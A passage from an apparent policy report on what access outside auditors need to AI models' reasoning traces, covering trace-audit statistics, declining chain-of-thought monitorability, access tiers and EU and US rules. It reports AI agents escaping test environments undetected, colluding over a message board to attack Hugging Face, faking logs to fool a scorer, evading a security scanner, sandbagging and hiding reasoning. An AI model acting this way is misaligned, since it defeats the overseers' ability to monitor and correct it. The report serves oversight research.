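A misbehavior rate of one in 10,000 is not an especially strict standard, because a model that handles a million tasks a day would still misbehave 100 times a day. Yet 2,500 hours of reading is more than a year of full-time work for one person, and five minutes per trace is optimistic. A trace of 20,000 tokens is about 15,000 words, which takes an hour to read at an ordinary pace.

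Auditors therefore need automated readers, which have to run where the traces are held unless the company will send tens of thousands of traces elsewhere. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) quotes a researcher who studied an incident in which an OpenAI model broke into the AI library Hugging Face. The researcher thought AI agents now produce too much activity for humans to realistically monitor without more AI.

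People still have to check the traces that automated readers flag. METR's sandbagging reader raised seven false alarms in 51 transcripts, or about 14%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag more than 5,000 of 37,500 traces, and staff would need about 430 hours to check them at five minutes each. An auditor could set a higher threshold for flagging, but the reader would then miss more real cases and the auditor would need a larger sample.

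The formula also works only if the traces are independent and represent whatever the auditor is making a claim about. Thirty thousand traces from 300 tasks, each run 100 times, are weaker evidence than traces from 30,000 different tasks. The calculation is invalid if the company picks the traces.

### What a trace can leave out

These calculations count only behaviour that a reader can recognise in a trace. A trace may omit the reason for a model's behaviour, or include a reason that had little to do with its answer. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects what drove the answer.

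To test this, METR gave models questions they could hardly answer without a clue, supplied the clue, and checked whether an automated reader could tell from the trace that the model had used it. When the clue was so complicated that the model had to reason in writing to use it, the trace almost always gave the reader enough information to tell. The reader was less reliable when the reasoning was simpler. Later experiments followed the same pattern. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes tests in which a model secretly worked on something other than its assigned problem. Readers with access to the traces were highly effective at detecting this when the model needed written reasoning to do the secret work.

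A trace is better evidence about a long scheme than about a quick decision. A model that sabotages a week's research has to plan and will probably write down part of the plan, but it may not need to write anything to slant one sentence to please its user. This fits the poor result on OpenAI's sycophancy test. In its review of a 2025 Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, METR said the model could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without this becoming obvious in Anthropic's tests, although it considered this unlikely.

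Auditors can also read too much into what a trace does contain. Apollo Research noticed that GPT-5 behaved honestly more often when its traces showed signs that it recognised it was being tested. Apollo first took this as evidence that the model behaved well because it had spotted the test, but later wrote that it no longer considered the correlation clear evidence. Another possible explanation is that the most obvious tests also gave the model the least incentive to be dishonest. To find out whether awareness affects behaviour, an auditor would have to change how obvious the test is and run the model again, which requires access to the model as well as its traces.

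### Signs of decline during 2026

In March 2026 the outlook for reading traces was fairly good. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested whether 13 reasoning models could follow instructions about the form of their own traces, such as writing only in lowercase letters. The researchers added such instructions to problems from existing benchmarks, making more than 13,000 tasks. Success rates for the frontier models ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote in the trace that they were failing to comply, but still didn't comply. They had even less control when they reasoned for longer.

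OpenAI found models' poor control over their reasoning traces reassuring, because a model that can't change the style of its trace on request is probably also bad at disguising its reasoning. However, asking a model to follow a harmless instruction only indirectly tests whether it can conceal a goal, and the researchers didn't know why control was so poor or whether it would remain poor.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. The system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra's traces contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. OpenAI told Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than its predecessors and that the company hadn't intended this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that monitoring models' thoughts would keep getting harder. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that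 within a year, reading traces will very probably no longer do what OpenAI relies on it to do.

Pachocki also co-wrote OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026), which tracked how much models can do without writing any reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Models could do more without written reasoning if they were better at predicting text after their initial training, or if they had certain changes of architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI called these measures imperfect proxies but concluded from them that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

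The effect of reinforcement learning is still unclear. In the March study, a small open model's control over its trace fell more than tenfold during this training. In December 2025, OpenAI had found no material loss of monitorability in two of its frontier training runs, though it warned that much larger runs might differ. The November result suggests that auditors shouldn't assume that a reassuring finding about one model applies to the next.

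AISI published its own evidence from testing models before release on 2 December. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The figures below come from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

| Test | Earlier models | Recent models |
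|---|---|---|
| Hardest maths problems solved with no written working, by the time a strong competition student would need | About 6 minutes at most | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Attempts to get out of a weakly protected test environment that succeeded without an alarm | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2) and 32% (a model codenamed DERWENT, whose developer AISI did not name) |

The maths result is more worrying for anyone who relies on traces. METR's clue experiment suggests that a trace is most dependable when the model has to write in order to think, and fewer problems now require it to. Using a wider set of tasks, another group reached a similar figure. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the length of task that Astra completes half the time without written reasoning at between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes. The same group had predicted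 from data up to April 2026 that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

The 45% figure comes from a test in which the monitor checked only the model's actions and never read its traces, so it shows that action records are becoming less reliable on their own. That strengthens the case for giving auditors traces, even if those are becoming less reliable too. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off and counted only the runs in which the model tried to escape. The model refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions.

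AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their traces. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following instructions, the test doesn't show how often they omit content in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for behaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

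Testing can also change the traces it produces. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Traces from ordinary use should be less affected, but they contain customers' private details.

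### What a clean set of traces is worth

Suppose an auditor draws 37,500 traces at random from a model's ordinary coding work and runs an automated reader that catches 80% of known examples of sabotage. Staff check the traces it flags and find only false alarms. The auditor can then report with 95% confidence that recognisable signs of sabotage appear in fewer than 1 in 10,000 such traces. A company's summaries of the traces could not support that finding.

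The finding applies only to that version of the model and that kind of work. Its strength depends on the examples used to test the reader. If they were cruder than real sabotage, the true catch rate may be well below 80%. At a 50% catch rate, the auditor would have needed 60,000 traces. AISI has used MALT, a collection of examples published by METR, to test how reliably different automated readers detect problem behaviour.

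Reading more traces cannot rule out sabotage that the model never writes about. An auditor can partly fill this gap by also checking the model's actions, because the damage may be visible even if the motive isn't. Traces from an evaluation are also harder to interpret because the model may know it is being tested. AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests. It did not conclude that they never would, because it had tried a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that the models behaved differently when they suspected an evaluation.

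An auditor can learn more from one bad trace than from thousands of clean ones, particularly if the model's actions match it. If the coding model in the leap-year example wrote that it would pass off a patch for one date as a general fix, and then did so, the auditor would have little doubt about what happened.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour somewhat reassuring. Sol cheated and concealed things fairly openly, and OpenAI caught and reported this, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer of these tendencies. Better training might have removed them, or the models might have learned to avoid detection, and the traces could look equally clean in both cases. METR thinks a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot distinguish the two, because that requires deep access to the company's internal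 systems.

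## Matching the level of access to the audit question

Users of census data can choose from established tiers of access, but auditors of AI companies have no agreed equivalent. In May 2026, the British security think tank RUSI hosted about 40 experts to discuss what counts as sufficient access for outside evaluators. According to RUSI's summary, *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, there was still no shared working definition.

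Several published schemes grade access to a model as a whole and treat reasoning traces as one item among many. The five tiers below combine those schemes with the census and health tiers and apply them to traces. This synthesis is new, and no company or regulator has adopted it.

### Five tiers of access to traces

| Tier | What the auditor sees | Claims it can test | What the company risks | Closest data tier |
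|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Summaries only | Answers, actions and trace summaries, as a customer would | What the model can do and how it behaves in public | Little more than it risks with any customer | Public tables |
| 2. Approved programs | Checked counts from a program that runs over the traces, but no trace text | How often a recognisable behaviour occurs | Trace text hidden in the results; staff and computing time | OpenSAFELY, or validation of code written on synthetic data |
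| 3. Raw traces through an API | Full traces for the auditor's own prompts | Whether the model cheats, deceives or holds back in tests | Some material for distillation; embarrassing quotations | Licensed file |
| 4. Stored traces | Traces from training, testing and internal use, which the auditor reads in a secure research environment | What the model did in a given period, and often why | Leaks of training methods, code or customers' details | Secure room |
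| 5. Near-employee access | Traces, the systems that record them, and the staff who run those systems | Whether the records are complete and the safeguards work as described | Nearly anything an employee could leak | Sworn status for people who audit the Census Bureau itself |

An API is the interface through which a program sends prompts to a model. Traces that an auditor collects through an API usually end up on the auditor's own computers, so the company depends on a contract to protect the traces, much as a statistical office does with a licensed file.

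The tiers are ordered by how much confidential material a person sees, which doesn't always match how much they can learn. A tier 2 program can search millions of traces from real work, whereas a tier 3 auditor sees only what their own prompts produce. But nobody at tier 2 can check what the program flags. With only the count from METR's sandbagging reader, an auditor would have reported seven suspected cases, all of them false alarms.

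*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which an outsider can run any process on a model without being able to copy its parameters, the numbers set by training. Tier 2 borrows from this idea and would give the outsider results from the traces without giving them the text.

### How the tiers compare with published schemes

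*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, October 2023) examines what outside researchers need from companies that keep their models private. Structured access means letting people use a model through a controlled interface without handing it over. Bucknall and Trager reviewed published research, interviewed AI researchers, and identified five kinds of access: sampling answers, fine-tuning (training the model further), inspecting the model's internals, modifying them, and seeing background information such as training data. They found that sampling was enough for many safety evaluations at the time but might not be for later models. They also found that researchers had dropped some projects because they couldn't get suitable access.

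Bucknall and Trager recommended special research APIs for trusted users. Among other things, these would let users keep working with an old version of a model after its replacement comes out, which auditors of reasoning traces also need. The proposal doesn't cover reasoning traces themselves, because it was published eleven months before OpenAI released o1.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., January 2026) proposes three access levels to clarify the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. It classes raw reasoning traces as black-box access, the shallowest kind, because a trace is text that the model puts out. But it puts transcripts of a company's own adversarial tests in its most generous category of disclosure. Very similar text can therefore fall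 at either end of the scheme, depending on whose prompts produced it. This is a good reason to separate tier 3 from tier 4.

Charnock and colleagues also treat time as part of access. The EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, yet outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a week or less. A week is too short to read many stored traces, even if the company shares them freely.

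The most detailed scheme grades how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with auditors taking less on trust at each successive level. The costs below are its loose estimates.

| Level | Typical length | Access to traces and logs | What the auditor still assumes | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
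| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Raw traces through an API | Most of what the company says is true | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of training and testing logs as well | The samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Detailed logs with cryptographic proof of where they came from | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
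| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs across the company's systems that reveal any tampering | Nobody has found an entirely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered the top two levels not yet feasible.

An assurance level depends on more than the access tier. Two auditors could read stored traces in the same secure room and reach different levels. If the company chose the traces, the auditor would have to assume the choice was fair, which is an AAL-2 assumption. An auditor who could confirm no traces were missing would be closer to AAL-3.

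None of these schemes has a level for tier 2, though Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share. They also mention an early trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AISI used PySyft software to let each side protect its secrets during an evaluation. The trial covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

### Trading access for data and computing power

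These proposals rest on expert judgement about which access is useful. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure how useful different kinds of access are. They also asked whether auditors could make up for a lack of deeper access with more queries or more computing power.

The researchers simulated auditors by training small neural networks, called probes, to carry out an audit. A probe h takes what the auditor can observe, S, and produces an estimate h(S) of what the auditor wants to know, such as whether a reply is a lie. They varied how deep the probe's access to the model went (ℓ), how much data it had (n) and how large it was (p). For each combination, they searched for the best score, P(ℓ, n, p). Another method might do better with the same resources, so P is a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve.

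They then looked for combinations of access level and number of queries that scored equally. Extra queries can make up for shallow access if an auditor with shallow access and 3,000 queries does as well as one with deep access and 100, but not if the auditor with shallow access never catches up.

In these experiments, the deeper levels of access gave views of a model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between its input and output. For the last two tasks below, the score is the chance that a probe rates a random dishonest example as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

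| Audit task | Models | What helped most | What deeper access added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe | Reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different one | 1,500 small classifiers | Deeper access | Raised the score by about 0.19 from a starting point of pure chance |
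| Detect lies by a language model | Four open-weight models | The hidden layer nearest the output | Raised the score by 0.13 with that layer, and by 0.01 or less with each further layer |

The first result makes sense because an auditor can see a gap between averages from a model's outputs alone, given enough of them. The second makes sense because the researchers chose each false response to look plausible, so an auditor could not tell from the prediction alone that the developer had swapped it.

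In lie detection, extra data only partly made up for the lack of access to hidden layers. Probes with 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers scored 0.90 on average, slightly worse than probes with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts (0.92). Probes with both one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. Results differed between models, and for Mistral's, one of the four, more data could make up for the missing layers.

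The probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lies they weren't trained on. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one unfamiliar kind, it fell to about chance, and deeper access made the results worse, possibly because the probes had learned the peculiarities of the lies they were trained on.

Goyal and colleagues didn't test reasoning traces or stored logs, though they name logs as a resource that others could add. Two of their tasks used tiny classifiers, and the third used a benchmark of lies, most of which researchers had provoked. Their numbers therefore don't apply to the five tiers, but some of their reasoning does. An auditor who wants to know how often something happens can probably do well at tier 2 with many traces. An auditor who suspects the company of doctoring its evidence has a problem like the one in the second task, because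 an edited trace may read normally. They would need to examine the system that recorded the trace, which requires tier 5.

### An example: subverting safeguards during internal use

Suppose a company claims that its new model has not tried to subvert the company's safeguards during internal use. Companies commonly use a model in-house for weeks or months before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

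An auditor can't assume that such a claim is true. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a new model because of incidents such as one in which the model deliberately worked around a security scanner. The model had openly described the workaround, both in its traces and in comments to its user.

With tier 3 access, the auditor can give the model thousands of tasks that tempt it to switch off a monitor, and read every trace. If the model never tries, the auditor can estimate an upper limit on how often it would try in tasks of that kind. But the claim is about what the model has already done in the company's own work. To apply the test results to that claim, the auditor has to assume that the invented tasks resemble the real work, that the model can't tell the two apart, and that staff were using the same version of the model that was tested.

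For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had raw traces from the best internal models of four companies, along with confidential information about how the companies used and monitored those models. The report concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. Companies can use this conclusion to decide what to guard against, but it doesn't establish whether any agent had tried to start a rogue deployment.

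An auditor with only API access would have had little chance of finding the behaviour involved in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills many of whose tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 joined the attack. This behaviour depended on hundreds of agents working at once, so an auditor who prompted one agent at a time would not have seen it. An auditor could not have recreated it afterwards either, because the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI said was no longer available even to its own researchers.

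The text the model had written was still available. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, read about 1,300 stored transcripts with raw traces at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the work. The incident happened during a test, not in everyday internal work, but an auditor checking the company's claim would need the same kind of evidence.

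The investigators learned from the traces why the agents acted. The record of actions showed agents breaking into another company's servers and faking parts of their own logs, which could easily be an attempt to hide from human overseers. In their reasoning, however, the agents mostly wanted to find out how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it. At least a fifth of them showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and wherever the investigators saw an agent explain why, it was trying to trick the scorer, not people. A company deciding how to respond would want to know whether its agents were trying to deceive a scorer or its staff.

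The traces were also more trustworthy than the action log in one way. At least 96 transcripts contained faked log entries that showed a different command or result from the real one, but the agents apparently didn't try to alter their reasoning.

Wijk and colleagues checked whether they had all the relevant transcripts by taking 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that their transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The method worked because the board was a record separate from the transcripts. For ordinary internal use, an auditor would need a similar record, such as the server's log of every request to the model.

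Reading the transcripts took a lot of computing power as well as access. Many ran to millions of tokens, and the investigators used roughly $400,000 of free API credits in six days. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. The investigators caught it making errors and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

For the claim about internal use, an auditor would do best to combine tiers. They could run an approved program over every stored trace from the period, then read the flagged traces in the secure environment. Because the program covers the whole archive, the auditor no longer has to estimate a rate from a sample. If the program catches each attempt with probability s and its misses are independent, it misses all k attempts with probability (1 − s)^k. When s is 80%, that probability is 20% for one attempt, 4% for two and under 1%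 for three.

A clean result would therefore be strong evidence against repeated attempts and weaker evidence against a single one. The independence assumption is optimistic, because a model that hides one attempt may hide the next in the same way. An archive of a million traces would also produce about 140,000 false alarms at the false-alarm rate of METR's sandbagging reader, so the auditor would need a second, stricter program before anyone started reading.

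Even then, the auditor could report only that they found no recognisable attempt in the traces the company had kept. They would need tier 5 to find out whether the company had kept all the traces and whether its training had taught the model to leave such attempts out of them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces something close to this, a four-month project inside OpenAI that will examine whether subversion occurs during internal deployment and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable, which amounts to asking how large s is.

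### Should auditors start with the least access or with broad access?

Security engineers usually give each person only the access their job requires, a principle called least privilege. Charnock and colleagues list it among the safeguards that could make deeper evaluations acceptable to companies. Bucknall and Trager similarly looked for "minimally sufficient access".

Limiting auditors' access has several advantages. Auditors can't leak a training method they never see, and those who work for several companies have less know-how to carry unintentionally from one to another. Stored traces may contain private details about customers who never agreed to let an auditor read them. Broad access also takes up staff time, so a company will grant it to very few people, whereas it might let dozens of outside groups work through an API. Goyal and colleagues point out that such groups are more independent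 than evaluators who work inside the company. Their lie-detection results also suggest that additional access can bring little benefit beyond a certain point.

People who favour broad access reply that auditors cannot request the minimum without already knowing which records matter, and this is often what they are trying to find out. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have access equivalent to an employee's. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model, for instance on whether its monitors cover everywhere the model runs.

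The best evidence for this side comes from the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions and planned a two-day visit. The search that produced the first 285 or so transcripts looked for signs of intrusion, which was too narrow. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it selected by looking for any use of the message board. The investigators say both return visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report.

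One researcher mentioned that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed requests from strangers on the board, but the agreement didn't allow the investigators to look into this. They also couldn't examine the message boards that agents had used in training since May, or the break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) makes clear that readers have to rely on OpenAI's own report for the periods before and after the attack.

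OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot that followed in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The research lab Transluce, one of the groups taking part, has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

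The better default depends mostly on the kind of claim. If a company says that its monitor catches 80% of known examples of sabotage, an auditor can test this with narrow access, because the auditor knows from the claim what to look at. But an auditor can support a claim that something never happened only by searching places that nobody pointed out, and a company that sets the scope can leave those places out, even unintentionally. For claims of this second kind, the advocates of broad access have the stronger argument.

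An auditor could start at the lowest tier that might prove the claim false, which won't always be tier 5. They could then have a right to move up if they find a flagged trace they can't explain, a gap in the records, or a likely cause outside the agreed scope. Brundage and colleagues propose quick independent mediation for disputes about access, and say that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses a request without a good reason. The Hugging Face investigators had no right to move up, and got four extra days and a better set of transcripts because OpenAI chose to offer them.

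## Who can require access and who decides on it

METR and Apollo Research have read hidden reasoning traces because companies agreed to show them. A company can withdraw that agreement, and it has an interest in which traces an auditor sees. Instead, a public authority could order the company to give access, or a neutral host that neither side controls could rule on requests and run the place where auditors work.

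### Three possible deciders

| Decider | Independence | Speed | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company under audit | Low, because it can choose the auditor, narrow the questions or refuse | Days or weeks if it is willing | High, because it admits few readers and keeps the traces on its own systems |
| A public authority | High towards the company, lower towards a government that may also be its customer | Months, unless it has approved auditors in advance | Good if the law binds officials and experts, but the state may become another holder of the secrets |
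| A neutral host | Depends on who pays it and whether it can compel the company | Slow to set up, then quick for routine requests | One more organisation that could leak, though it can keep traces off auditors' computers |

The company's speed is an advantage. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, published their report the month after the attack. But companies don't always reveal problems themselves. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter and O'Keefe, 2026) notes that independent researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had attacked the software service RubyGems in May. An auditor who investigated only the incidents a company listed could miss a case like that.

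A public body can't necessarily require access. The UK's AISI, for example, has no regulation to enforce, so if a company stopped cooperating, AISI could complain but couldn't compel it to continue. In this respect AISI is closer to METR than to a regulator.

In 2018, Facebook let a neutral host, an academic body called Social Science One, choose researchers to receive data on the links its users shared. Facebook took until February 2020 to deliver the main dataset, and in 2021 it admitted that it had accidentally left out about half of its US users. Social Science One could pick researchers without Facebook's approval, but it couldn't make the company deliver the data faster, and it didn't know that some were missing. A host for reasoning traces would probably have the same problems unless a law backed it.

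### What the EU can demand

The European Union has the strongest formal powers over AI companies. Its AI Act gives them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. *Article 92* of the Act lets the office evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or when a company's documents don't show whether the company is complying. The Commission can demand access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

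The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The company may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. This access is close to tier 5, and the rules apply whether or not the company agrees.

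Neither text mentions reasoning traces. If a company's staff can read the raw trace of a new prompt, the Commission could presumably demand the same view. Its access to stored traces is less certain, because both texts grant access to a "model", and a company might argue that stored traces are business records and not part of the model. The Commission could then try to request them as documents or information under Article 91 of the Act. Naming traces and logs in the regulation would have avoided this argument.

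The Commission may also require a company to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This stops the company from learning which behaviours the evaluators suspect and preparing an answer. But the company then can't tell whether an evaluator copied ten thousand traces, so somebody else would have to keep that log.

The regulation lists ties that the Commission must consider when it judges an expert's independence. They include contracts with the company under evaluation "or any other provider" over at least the previous 12 months. Apollo Research and Transluce agreed to work inside OpenAI in 2026, so those agreements could count against them even in an evaluation of a Google model. The rule doesn't exclude them automatically, but if the Commission applied it strictly, it would lose some of the few people with experience reading frontier models' traces.

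A company can object to an expert, but the Commission decides whether to end the appointment. It may do so if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, but it is short of staff. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit, assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the rules for the riskiest models.

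Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. They were requests for information, a milder step than demanding access to a model. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, had complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). Benifei urged the office to use its powers more actively.

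### What the Code of Practice says about traces

The code of practice is more specific than the Act and names chains of thought, but it is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show compliance with the Act in other ways. Meta declined to sign the code when it came out in 2025.

Signatories to the code of practice for general-purpose AI must have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an online reference article, describes two exemptions. A model is exempt if it is "similarly safe" to another that already complies, and a company is exempt if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The second exemption is awkward because the company can make the job unattractive, for example by offering only a week's access under strict terms.

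The code goes further for models already on the market. Signatories are to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the chains of thought of both where these are available. This is tier 3 access and the clearest commitment in any of the rules covered here to show outsiders raw traces. But the company sets the criteria for choosing evaluators and handles their applications, and the access doesn't cover traces stored from the company's internal use.

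ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the code lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as a possible safety measure. A company that relies on reading reasoning traces to keep a model safe therefore has to take any decline in their quality into account. A signatory is also supposed to describe changes that affect how well safety measures work in its report to the AI Office on each model. The code gives the example of a chain of thought that becomes less legible to humans.

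A 2025 paper co-written by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki asked developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models are. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), the EU's code of practice makes this reporting a formal requirement. Since OpenAI signed the code, the AI Office should hear about the drop in visible reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The public and other auditors may not, because companies don't have to publish these reports in full.

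The same reports must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples help an official see what a test looked like, but they are nearly useless for estimating how often a behaviour occurs. If none of the five shows the behaviour, the official can say with 95% confidence only that it occurs in fewer than about 45% of runs.

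### American state laws and the White House Accord

No American law discussed here gives an auditor a right to see a model's reasoning trace. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify what they claim. The report concludes that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

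Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework that includes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, it must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but it can comply by disclosing that none were. The law doesn't specify what evaluators may see, and it never mentions reasoning traces.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A company would often discover the deception by reading the model's reasoning trace, but it doesn't have to submit the trace with its report, so officials would have to judge a disputed case from the company's description.

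New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that brought it close to SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. It also does not mention reasoning traces. Ziosi adds that Illinois has adopted a similar framework.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, goes further on outside audits than either state law, but it has no legal force. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord's four layers of control are internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety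 Accord*).

The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the third layer, under which each company is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The clause doesn't specify what the auditor may see, who chooses the auditor or who settles disputes.

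An auditor could still use those words. To test a monitor that reads reasoning traces, an auditor has to compare its alerts with the traces themselves, including those that raised no alert. A company that showed its auditor only summaries would struggle to claim that it had kept its promise.

Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said of the companies, "they're really going to be policing each other". Competitors have a motive to expose one another's failures, but they are also the people a company would least want to see its traces, so in practice auditors picked by each company would do the policing.

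### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The EU has already had to deal with companies that hold data about their own conduct and cite trade secrets to avoid sharing it. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers access to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so that they can study the risks of these services. A national regulator decides which researchers get access.

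Suppose a sociologist in Utrecht wants to know whether a video platform's recommendations lead teenagers to self-harm videos. The platform has its European headquarters in Dublin, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides on access. The sociologist can apply to it directly or through the Dutch regulator, which would give a first opinion.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
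| Vet the applicant and decide whether to send the platform a formal request | Irish regulator | 80 working days |
| Ask for changes to the request | Platform | 15 days |
| Rule on the proposed changes | Irish regulator | 15 days |
| Provide the data | Platform | Set by the regulator in its request |

To pass the vetting, the sociologist must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also explain why they need these particular data and promise to make the results available free of charge. The platform does not decide whether the sociologist meets these conditions.

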